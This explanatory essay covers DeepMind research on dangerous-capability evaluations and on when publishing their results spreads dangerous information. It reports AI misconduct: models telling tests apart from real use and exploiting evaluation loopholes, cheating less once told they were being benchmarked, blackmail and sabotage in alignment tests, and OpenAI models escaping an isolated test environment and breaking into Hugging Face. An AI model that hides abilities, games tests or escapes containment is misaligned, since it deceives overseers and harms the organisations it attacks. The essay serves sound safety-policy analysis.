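# Google DeepMind researchers on the hazards and benefits of publishing dangerous-capability evaluations

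## What are dangerous-capability evaluations, and why report their results?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could cause very large harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, because such models pick up abilities in training that nobody set out to give them. The results help a company decide whether to train a model, release it or restrict access to it. Governments, rival developers, scientists and the public also have reasons to want the results, since they cannot easily find out for themselves what an unreleased model can do. But a detailed account of a dangerous ability can help to spread it, which makes it harder to decide how much they should see.

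In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers should run such tests throughout a model's development and report the results. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. The others came from the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4, and several universities and policy institutes. The paper is therefore a joint research position and did not bind Google DeepMind to anything, although the company publicised it on its website. There, Shevlane (2023) summarised the proposal for general readers in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*. The company's own rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, followed a year later.

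### Abilities, inclinations and extreme risk

In 2023, developers already tested their models for racial and gender bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but very few tests addressed catastrophic risks. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests for "extreme risks", meaning harm roughly on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or comparable social and political disruption, such as a war between states. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

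They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. A model might do so, for instance, by pursuing long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it, or by resisting shutdown. They expected alignment to be harder to test, because a model has to behave well across a very wide range of situations, and a chatbot's statement that it does not mind being switched off is poor evidence of how it would act if it had a real chance to prevent it.

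A model might be able to write attack software but refuse every request for it. A capability test should still detect the ability, since a determined user may get around the refusals. Testers therefore rely on elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do by prompting it, fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) or giving it tools. The authors also recommended testing at several points in development, because results from a model that has already gone through safety training may reveal little about what the underlying model can do.

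The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. A model capable of cyber-offence could find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and evade detection once inside a network. As a coding assistant, it could also plant subtle bugs for later use. Weapons acquisition includes giving workable instructions for a biological weapon. Situational awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use, which would let it behave differently in each case and so evade human oversight. The other six are deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development, and self-proliferation, the ability to escape a developer's control and keep itself running elsewhere.

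The authors' rule of thumb is therefore to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this deliberately pessimistic assumption, a developer can't argue that a model is safe because most users mean well or because it has behaved well so far. A model can count as highly dangerous without having every ability the harm requires, since a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply what is missing. A developer could still release such a model, but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

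Companies have since applied something close to this rule in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is, if anything, stricter than the 2023 rule, since the companies added safeguards without proof that the models had this ability.

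*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that capability tests show what a model can do, but risk also depends on factors outside the model, so evaluation results, even positive ones, cannot measure risk on their own. Shevlane and colleagues accepted much of this from the start. They excluded risks that arise mainly from how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, because they thought testing a model reveals less about those risks.

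### From test results to decisions

In the 2023 paper's workflow, before training a new model, the developer tests weaker ones, taken from earlier training runs or built as experiments, and tries to forecast from their scores what the larger model will be able to do. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment, which the developer uses to decide whether to start. During training, the developer repeats the tests at regular intervals. A sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause the run while researchers look for the cause. They might then change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model, but any change should fix the underlying problem and not just the test score. The paper also advises developers to have other projects ready to use the idle computers and not to promise customers or investors a release date.

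Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal tests, because the developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it, though they suggested giving the job to a team independent of the model's builders. Outside researchers would also get access before release, probably through an interface that lets them send the model requests, and could explore it or test for particular properties. Independent auditors would have the narrower task of helping to judge whether release is safe.

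All of this evidence informs a deployment risk assessment, which covers whether to release the model and with what guardrails. The developer might limit the number of users, withhold tools such as web browsing, forbid fine-tuning or filter the model's outputs. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, explained that Google DeepMind's tests should trigger some time before an ability becomes critical, and that the company had since committed to putting deployment or security measures in place when the tests trigger.

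Testing continues after release because users discover new uses and ways of prompting, and developers update their models. The authors wanted developers to monitor models in use, write new tests based on what they see, and stay ready to restrict or withdraw a model. A model could even need testing before the company uses it internally, since one that helps engineers write code could insert weaknesses into it. A model found to have dangerous abilities needs to be isolated from other systems, closely monitored, and protected against insiders and hostile states.

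The external part of this scheme has lagged. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of external auditors under-developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reported that, until recently, external tests were often run only on the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests miss everything that happens earlier in the workflow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in that conclusion, since it is working to become an "embedded" evaluator with the same access as an employee,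 but its point about timing still holds.

There are signs that outside evaluators are getting deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. This pilot exercise concerned misalignment in AI agents used inside the companies. Companies and evaluators describe outside access inconsistently, so *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a common vocabulary covering access to the model, information about it, and time.

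### Who should learn the results

The last part of the workflow is reporting. Developers know how their models performed on internal tests and what safety problems came up, but Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this remains undisclosed. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers consider ways of reporting evaluation results, or extracts from the risk assessments that rely on them, to people outside the company. Their paper describes four kinds of transparency, with different audiences, and does not propose sharing everything with everyone.

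Incident reporting is a structured way for a developer to share a worrying test result with other developers, third parties or regulators without having to make it public. Another developer that learns of the result can avoid training a system with the same problem. A regulator can hold the reporting developer to account and, in the authors' more ambitious version, add the training method to a list of high-risk or banned approaches.

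California has since passed a law requiring a related confidential channel. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up one mechanism for reporting "critical safety incidents" and another for large developers to confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility. The legislature will receive an annual report on the incidents the office has reviewed, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. The 2023 proposal was broader in one respect, because it treated a concerning test result as worth reporting even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

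A developer can also share its risk assessment before it releases a model. The assessment would contain the test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the release is safe. Auditors, outside researchers, regulators or the public could then look for flaws in the argument while the developer can still change its decision. The paper leaves open how widely the developer should share the assessment.

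METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that private sharing can produce real criticism. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public could learn of that disagreement without seeing the private evidence.

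The terms of such an arrangement matter. In this case Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked under tighter conditions for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Both reviews appeared months after the mid-July date, so they are better evidence that outsiders can scrutinise a private assessment than that they can do so in time to affect a release.

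The case for publication is strongest for scientific reporting, which aims to prompt further work by the research community. Shevlane and colleagues hoped that findings about situational awareness might open new areas of study, as early findings of gender and racial bias in models did in fairness research. Researchers can hardly build on a finding without knowing something about how the testers obtained it, so reporting only that a model passed or failed is not enough. Still, testers can publish a method and a result without publishing every test question or the most effective prompts.

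Educational demonstrations are for policymakers, the public and a company's own leaders, who may have little use for a table of scores. The authors suggested videos or interactive displays of a worrying ability, accompanied by the test results as evidence of rigour. A minister who has watched a model find and exploit a software flaw can better judge a proposed regulation, and the demonstration can be held in private. A written summary can serve some of the same people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws general trends from two years of research on more than 30 systems, for readers in policy, industry and the wider public.

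### What the tests can miss

Shevlane and colleagues listed six limitations of model evaluation, including the immaturity of outside auditing. People may also fail to imagine a particular route to disaster, society may prove less resilient than expected, and a model that looks harmless today may gain abilities by using tools that do not yet exist. Some abilities emerge only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones, the first step in the researchers' own workflow, may give no warning.

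Testers can also fail to find abilities that a model already has. The paper's example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance, with no change to the model itself. A negative result therefore means that particular testers did not elicit the ability with the methods and time they had. That time is getting shorter. Axios reported in July 2026 that the pace of development and the cost of computing were putting pressure on evaluators just as abilities became harder to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists more reliable elicitation, and ways to infer rare or suppressed abilities, among the problems that need research.

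A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. The 2023 paper raised this mainly as a possibility. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, also co-wrote the 2023 paper, though more than 100 experts contributed to the report. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, explicitly tentative experiment from that November, in which adding one line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%.

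The sixth limitation is overtrust. People may trust test results so much that a developer releases a risky model under a false sense of security. This danger grows as decisions depend more on the tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on them. Reporting can make overtrust worse or better. A short public statement that a model stayed below some danger level encourages confidence without letting readers check the result, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that public reports of safety evaluations often lack detail. To judge how far to trust a reassuring result, outsiders need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, and with which prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The same details would be the most useful to someone trying to draw that ability out of a similar model.

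## How could publishing an evaluation cause harm?

In the paper that recommended dangerous-capability evaluations, Shevlane and colleagues also listed ways that running and reporting them could backfire. They worried mainly about information hazards, the risks of harm from spreading true information. A tester might release a result, a test dataset, an elicitation technique or a trained model, and somebody might use it to gain a dangerous ability that they would otherwise have lacked or gained later, leading to harm. Who benefits depends on what the tester releases.

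### What testers can give away

If a developer reports that its model can break into well-defended networks without human help, a government that had doubted this was possible has reason to think the ability is worth funding and may start its own attack programme. Shevlane and colleagues also feared that results could prompt investment in new weapons and in digital methods of oppressing citizens. They asked developers, auditors and researchers to be cautious about sharing such results, but gave no rule for deciding which are too dangerous to share.

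The Google DeepMind researchers compared the problem with the atomic bomb, repeating a saying that the bomb's most valuable secret in the 1940s was that it was possible. Ord (2022), whom they cite, makes the slightly weaker claim in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that feasibility was one of the most important secrets. Governments did not know even roughly how much a bomb would cost, and a government that spent too little would lose its money and have no weapon. Knowing that a bomb could work removed much of that risk. Ord's example is the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima. Only the second expansion followed proof that a bomb could work. In 1942 the Soviets had a stolen summary of British research and reports that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, which was good evidence of what rival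 scientists believed. A government today might likewise learn something from how seriously a company treats a test result, even if the company never publishes the result.

Test datasets are dual use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful purposes. A dataset for finding out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is a collection of realistic attack problems, and another developer could fine-tune a model on them, which would make it better at cyberattacks. The obvious remedy is to keep the dataset private. Shevlane and colleagues suggest this for some tests, though mainly to stop developers from training models to pass them.

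The 2023 paper offers a rough criterion for elicitation techniques, which may also work on similar models. Testers should be most careful with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or time-consuming experiments to find, because a malicious user could not easily have found them alone. Publishing standard methods reveals much less. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for auditing, but no instructions that would enable misuse.

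Testers may also deliberately train a dangerous model to study it. If someone steals or leaks the model, the recipient gets a working tool and needs far less skill than someone who has only read a paper. Shevlane and colleagues worried more about researchers whose method of producing the dangerous ability would be new research than about those who fine-tune an existing model with off-the-shelf methods. They compared the former to "gain-of-function" research in virology, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities, and said the AI work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment before it starts.

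### What competitors learn

Sharing results can also lead competitors to cut safety work, even if no one misuses a model. A developer that shares results before a release may alert competitors to a coming product, who may then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Scores on dangerous-capability tests also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a company that sees a rival's high score may conclude that it is falling behind and cut safety work to catch up.

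Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested that developers share more about alignment than about capability. Under their illustrative policy, a developer promptly reports unexpected or important alignment problems to other developers. It describes the model's training only in outline, unless a class of training methods is causing the problem and other developers need the details to avoid it. It reports dangerous capabilities only when a model passes certain thresholds, which can be set high to avoid revealing fine detail. It shares more once it has released the model.

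In an example with invented numbers, a developer tests its models on 20 cyberattack tasks. Its previous model completed 6 and its new model completes 15. Developers have agreed to notify each other when a model completes at least 14. A rival has run the same test on its own model, which completed 9, and knows the developer sent no notice about the previous model.

| What the rival can work out | From the full scores | From the threshold notice |
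|---|---|---|
| New model's score | 15 | 14 to 20 |
| Previous model's score | 6 | 0 to 13 |
| Improvement | 9 tasks | 1 to 20 tasks |
| Rival's distance behind | 6 tasks | 5 to 11 tasks |

The rival can see a jump of nine tasks in the full scores and guess that a much better coding product is coming. If it sees only the notice, it can't tell whether the model barely crossed the threshold or solved every task. It still learns that it is at least five tasks behind, so the policy reduces the pressure to rush without removing it. A regulator that receives only the notice can't tell how far the model passed the threshold either. If the developers had set the threshold at 18, the rival would have learned nothing from this model, but nobody would have received a warning.

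Companies have since taken steps that resemble both halves of the policy. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies had tested each other's models for misalignment, among other things, and posted the results. Those models were already public, so neither company had to reveal an alignment problem in a product its rival had not yet seen. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced, before a broad release, that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that the company would at first limit the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI made the announcement publicly while it was preparing to sell shares, and investors could read the warning as evidence of a powerful product.

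### Models that learn the test

Publishing a test can also ruin it, because a developer may then train a model on the questions. This could happen by accident, since much training data comes from the internet, or on purpose to pass an outside audit, which Shevlane and colleagues compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Either way, the model's good behaviour on the test would probably not carry over to other situations. The researchers propose held-out evaluations, which the developer or auditor keeps private so that nobody trains models on them. These tests should also differ enough from the training tasks that a model can't pass just because the tasks are familiar.

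Anthropic researchers have since produced good evidence of this effect in an alignment evaluation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a published test in which a model can blackmail or sabotage people to reach its goals. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas. When the training responses were carefully written, the rate of misbehaviour on such tests fell from 22% to about 3%, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. They called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They also had to use models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the test, to be sure the models had not already learned the scenario.

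Publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation can distort its scores in either direction. A model that has seen the solutions may score too high and cause a false alarm. If a developer trains its model to refuse or fail the published tasks, the score will be too low, even though the model may still have the ability. Held-out evaluations guard against both errors, but outsiders then largely have to trust that the test is good. The 2023 paper also raises a slower problem that secrecy does not solve. If developers keep discarding training methods whose models fail the tests, they may end up selecting for methods that produce models which behave well only when tested.

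Testers can do harm even if they publish nothing, which is why Shevlane and colleagues wanted safety protocols for testing. According to CSIS, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw before breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

### When rivals already expect the result

The atomic bomb comparison assumes that somebody was in doubt. Shevlane and Dafoe, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, had already worked out when that assumption matters. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) asks whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. A publication gives attackers little help if they could not apply it, or if they would soon have discovered the same thing or learned it from one another, which the paper calls "counterfactual possession". The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone",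 skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

Ord's history illustrates both limits. After news of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised within about a week of one another that a chain reaction might be possible, so silence from any one of them would have protected very little. American researchers later published their discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, but the Soviets did not notice the article for three years, until their spies had drawn attention to plutonium. Even certainty that a weapon works may not be enough to make it spread widely. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that nuclear weapons never spread as widely as people had expected, although everyone knew after 1945 that they were possible.

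News that a capability is feasible matters most to an organisation that has the money, people and equipment but is not yet convinced. A released model matters more to people without those resources. So a developer can't judge a disclosure only by whether its strongest rival already knows the information. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about states, which may be able to reproduce research that many weaker groups could not. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

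Defenders must also be able to act on the information. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, so publishing software flaws often improves security once the company has had time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and people can't just stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

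On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

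By December, anyone who followed the field knew that AI could find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The more specific news in December was that such weaknesses exist in cryptography people rely on now, and that two companies had found them independently. That gives a hostile government with a capable model a strong reason to search for them, and the companies also narrowed the search a little by ruling out the post-quantum standards.

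Defenders, however, could act on the announcement without knowing the attack, by moving to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Partial disclosure is therefore unusually well suited to this case. By contrast, if a test found that a model could help design a dangerous virus, there might be no vaccine or treatment available, and a public warning might help attackers more than defenders.

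The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but it is somewhat at odds with the companies' secrecy. Withholding methods would gain almost nothing if adversaries were certain to find them very soon, so the companies presumably expect to gain some time. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that they should not count on gaining much. In 1940 the Soviets inferred that the Americans had a bomb project because the names of prominent physicists had begun to disappear from journals. They later compared two editions of the Smyth Report, the official American account of the bomb's development, and learned the importance of a reactor problem from a sentence that the Americans had removed.

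### Has publication sped anything up?

No one seems to have directly measured whether publishing dangerous-capability results has spurred work on those capabilities. The nearest estimate concerns general ability. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) studied how other laboratories came to build models similar to GPT-3. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Cottier could not separate the effect of publication from the effects of inside knowledge and later hype. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that the work had already begun but that GPT-3 gave it "an organizational push".

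The reasons behind the estimate fit the Goldilocks idea well. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of the same project, Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important accelerating factor. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, and mainly lacked the insight that such models would be so useful. Smaller groups lacked computing power, which publicity could not supply. Excitement surged only after people posted demonstrations of GPT-3 online, not when the paper appeared. This is a reason to be careful with the vivid demonstrations that Shevlane and colleagues recommended for policymakers and the public.

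More recent evidence is suggestive at best. In *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), a contributor to METR's test suite argues that METR's well-known graph of the length of tasks AI can complete probably attracted investment, pointing out that the venture capital firm Sequoia cited it as the one exponential curve to bet on. A commenter replied that the trend reflects computing power and technical discoveries, and that several of the models on the graph predate its publication. Neither measured what investors would have done without the graph.

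The closest case involving a dangerous capability is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find software flaws and build attacks from them. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, compared these abilities to nuclear weapons and said that China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability", then presented two rival tools. This is the reaction the 2023 paper warned about, but Zhou also had products to promote, and the company might have built them anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* notes that OpenAI was reportedly only about six months behind with a comparable model, so at least one rival had little need to be told that such a model was possible.

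### The case for sharing anyway

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, made the opposing case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). He wanted evaluators to share test tasks, results, discussions of strengths and weaknesses, and even some details of how they had built AI agents. He accepted that this would speed up AI development somewhat, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than the harm from that acceleration.

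The argument is that policymakers and more cautious people inside AI companies were more likely to act on clear evidence than people already rushing to build larger models. Those people knew the technology well and were short of computers and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. Developers who underestimate their models may also protect them poorly or trust tests that the models can recognise. Christiano added that slower progress later would offset some of the acceleration, because early investment uses up easy improvements that companies would otherwise make later, when time to prepare is more valuable.

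Cottier's account of GPT-3 counts against this view, because the news did influence leading laboratories. Both could be right about their own time, since DeepMind and Google still needed convincing about scale in 2020, and far fewer people in the industry did by 2023. The larger limitation is that Christiano was mainly concerned with AI systems taking over, and weighed better understanding against faster progress. The estimate does not cover the harm from giving a terrorist a useful prompt or a dataset of weapons questions. It therefore supports publishing scores more than it supports publishing all the materials behind them.

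Developers can also get many of the benefits of openness without full publication. They could share complete tests privately with governments, other developers and trusted evaluators, and publish a small, partly random sample of tasks with transcripts of the model's attempts. Readers could then check whether the tasks were realistic and whether the model failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken tool. Random selection would make it harder for the developer to show only its best work. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, even a few tasks might be too dangerous to publish. Private sharing need not add much competitive pressure, because a rival can run the tests on its own model without learning how the developer's model scored.

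## Which of their own tests have DeepMind's researchers published?

Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), summarises the results of dangerous-capability evaluations in words and gives no scores, so readers could not tell how close any model had come to a worse result. The stronger models could solve various entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. In conversations with study participants, the models sometimes deceived or influenced people, with mixed results overall. Experts rated the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information that would lead to catastrophic harm. Google promised more detail in an upcoming paper, as part of a commitment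 to "ongoing transparency".

That paper was *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues. Phuong described its tests in a July 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. Google also ran many of these tests on Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues published the scores in *Gemma 2* (2024), beside those of Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 models.

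### Four groups of tests

The hacking tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. Phuong called them toy examples because people design them mainly for entertainment and training. The team used the published InterCode-CTF collection, a set of its own, and challenges based on Hack The Box, a hacking-practice site. It left out the InterCode challenges that need internet access for security reasons, so its scores are not comparable with other developers'.

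The persuasion tests were studies with human participants. In one, a participant and the model played two friends catching up after a long time, and 82% of those who talked to Gemini 1.5 Pro said they felt a personal connection. In another, participants expected a chatbot that would help them learn new things, but the model had a secret goal, such as getting them to click a suspicious link. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded with 36% of participants, though Riviere and colleagues thought people were probably more trusting because they were taking part in a study. In a third, the models were poor at spreading falsehoods. Humans who argued for the wrong answer to a simple factual question moved participants' beliefs towards it by 23% on average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 3%. In a fourth, participants were asked to give part of a £20 bonus to charity, and the models did no better than no chatbot.

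Self-proliferation tests cover skills such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a language model on a rented server. In one task, the model must build a product that people would pay for. Phuong considered self-proliferation one of the less likely threats. Related tests measure whether a model can do simple machine-learning research, which it might use to improve itself. Self-reasoning tests check whether a model can work out relevant facts about its own situation and use them in a task.

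If a model fails every task, its pass rate doesn't show when it will start to succeed, so the team also measured how much help a model needs. Testers split a task into milestones and see which ones the model can reach alone. Where it gets stuck, a person can choose the best of several next steps the model proposes. If none works, a person demonstrates the solution, and the testers calculate how likely the model was to produce it.

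The total is measured in bits, the standard unit of information. For example, choosing one of eight equally likely options supplies three bits. Demonstrating something the model had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing itself supplies about ten. Phuong hoped this number would fall fairly smoothly as models improved, so that the team could plot it over time and predict when a model would need no help.

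| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF challenges solved | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 | 34 of 76 |
| In-house hacking challenges solved | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Hack The Box challenges solved | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed alone | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation milestones reached | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
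| Bits of help needed for all ten tasks | 13,026 | 11,046 | 12,462 |

The three models look identical when judged by the self-proliferation tasks they completed. Measured in bits, Gemini 1.5 Pro needed about 15% less help than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but it was still very far from completing the tasks without help.

### Did easy tests make publication safer?

In the 2024 talk, Phuong said that scores on most of the tests rose by 20%, or 10% for some persuasion measures, between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed two or three months later. The team then tried to raise the scores through elicitation and gained about another 30% within a few weeks. In late 2023, it had also asked experienced forecasters when leading models would reach certain Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which, under the Frontier Safety Framework, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened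 risk of severe harm. The forecasts for some of the levels were 2025 or 2027.

Phuong concluded that the team needed harder tests and clear thresholds for acting on the results. The existing tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where a model passing them would justify radical action, and their link to the real threats was "very rough".

The tests' low difficulty probably made them safer to publish. A criminal gains little from a model that has practised on beginners' hacking puzzles, and many such puzzles were already public. Riviere and colleagues link the in-house hacking set to a public code repository. But neither Phuong nor the team's written summaries gave the low difficulty as a reason for publishing.

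Easy tests are also less informative once models begin to pass them. A model that fails an easy test after a serious attempt at elicitation almost certainly can't do the harder thing that people fear. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 82% of the InterCode challenges, but readers learn little from that about whether it could attack a real company. The harder tests that Phuong wanted would measure that better, but they would also be more useful to an attacker as training material.

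Elicitation techniques, by contrast, can be valuable however easy the test is. Phuong said that the earlier scores were too low and gave the size of the improvement, but did not explain how the team achieved it. The talk was short, so the omission may not have been a safety decision.

### The reasons for openness in 2024

In August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the suite was the broadest published so far and that, as far as they knew, it had informed the design of tests at other organisations. They were especially happy to have helped develop norms for releasing open models through the Gemma 2 tests, and proud of "setting the bar on transparency", which they hoped other laboratories would follow. These are good reasons to publish methods and results, but they did not weigh them there against the information hazards that Farquhar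 had helped to describe a year earlier.

The case for publishing test results is strongest for Gemma 2. Google can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or control what they do with it, so outsiders have unusually strong reasons to want to know what it can do. Riviere and colleagues expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk, because larger and more powerful open models were already available. Readers can use the team's scores to check part of that reasoning. But the team tested versions that Google had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful content, and anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

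They were also much less open about CBRN threats, reporting only that the models' knowledge was low, whereas they published scores for each test of hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation. The biological, radiological and nuclear questions came from an internal dataset, and their report gives no reason for omitting the scores. Safety and keeping the test valid are good reasons to withhold the questions, but they apply less clearly to withholding a low score.

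Shah and colleagues also claimed that the tests of Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. This is plausible for hacking and self-proliferation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of the Hack The Box challenges and completed none of the self-proliferation tasks, and a further 30% improvement would probably not have changed those results much. But such a conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried, and it goes out of date quickly when scores rise as fast as Phuong described.

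### Private challenges for cyberattacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues kept the challenges private in the next major hacking study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that used at least 10% of the resources an attack needed. Ten security experts at Google estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. Preparing the attack software took the largest share, about 36% on average.

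The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges aimed at these bottlenecks, allowing it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small syntax errors or got stuck trying minor variations of the same idea. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Within months, Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better at helping attackers, though it still reached no CCL, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

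All 50 challenges came from the private library of an outside supplier, Pattern Labs. The stated reason for using unpublished challenges was to reduce the risk that they had appeared in models' training data. The test is therefore a held-out evaluation that Google can reuse on later models. Other researchers can read the method in detail but can't repeat the experiment without access to the library. The paper also only outlines the software that let the model act as an agent, and gives no reason for omitting the details.

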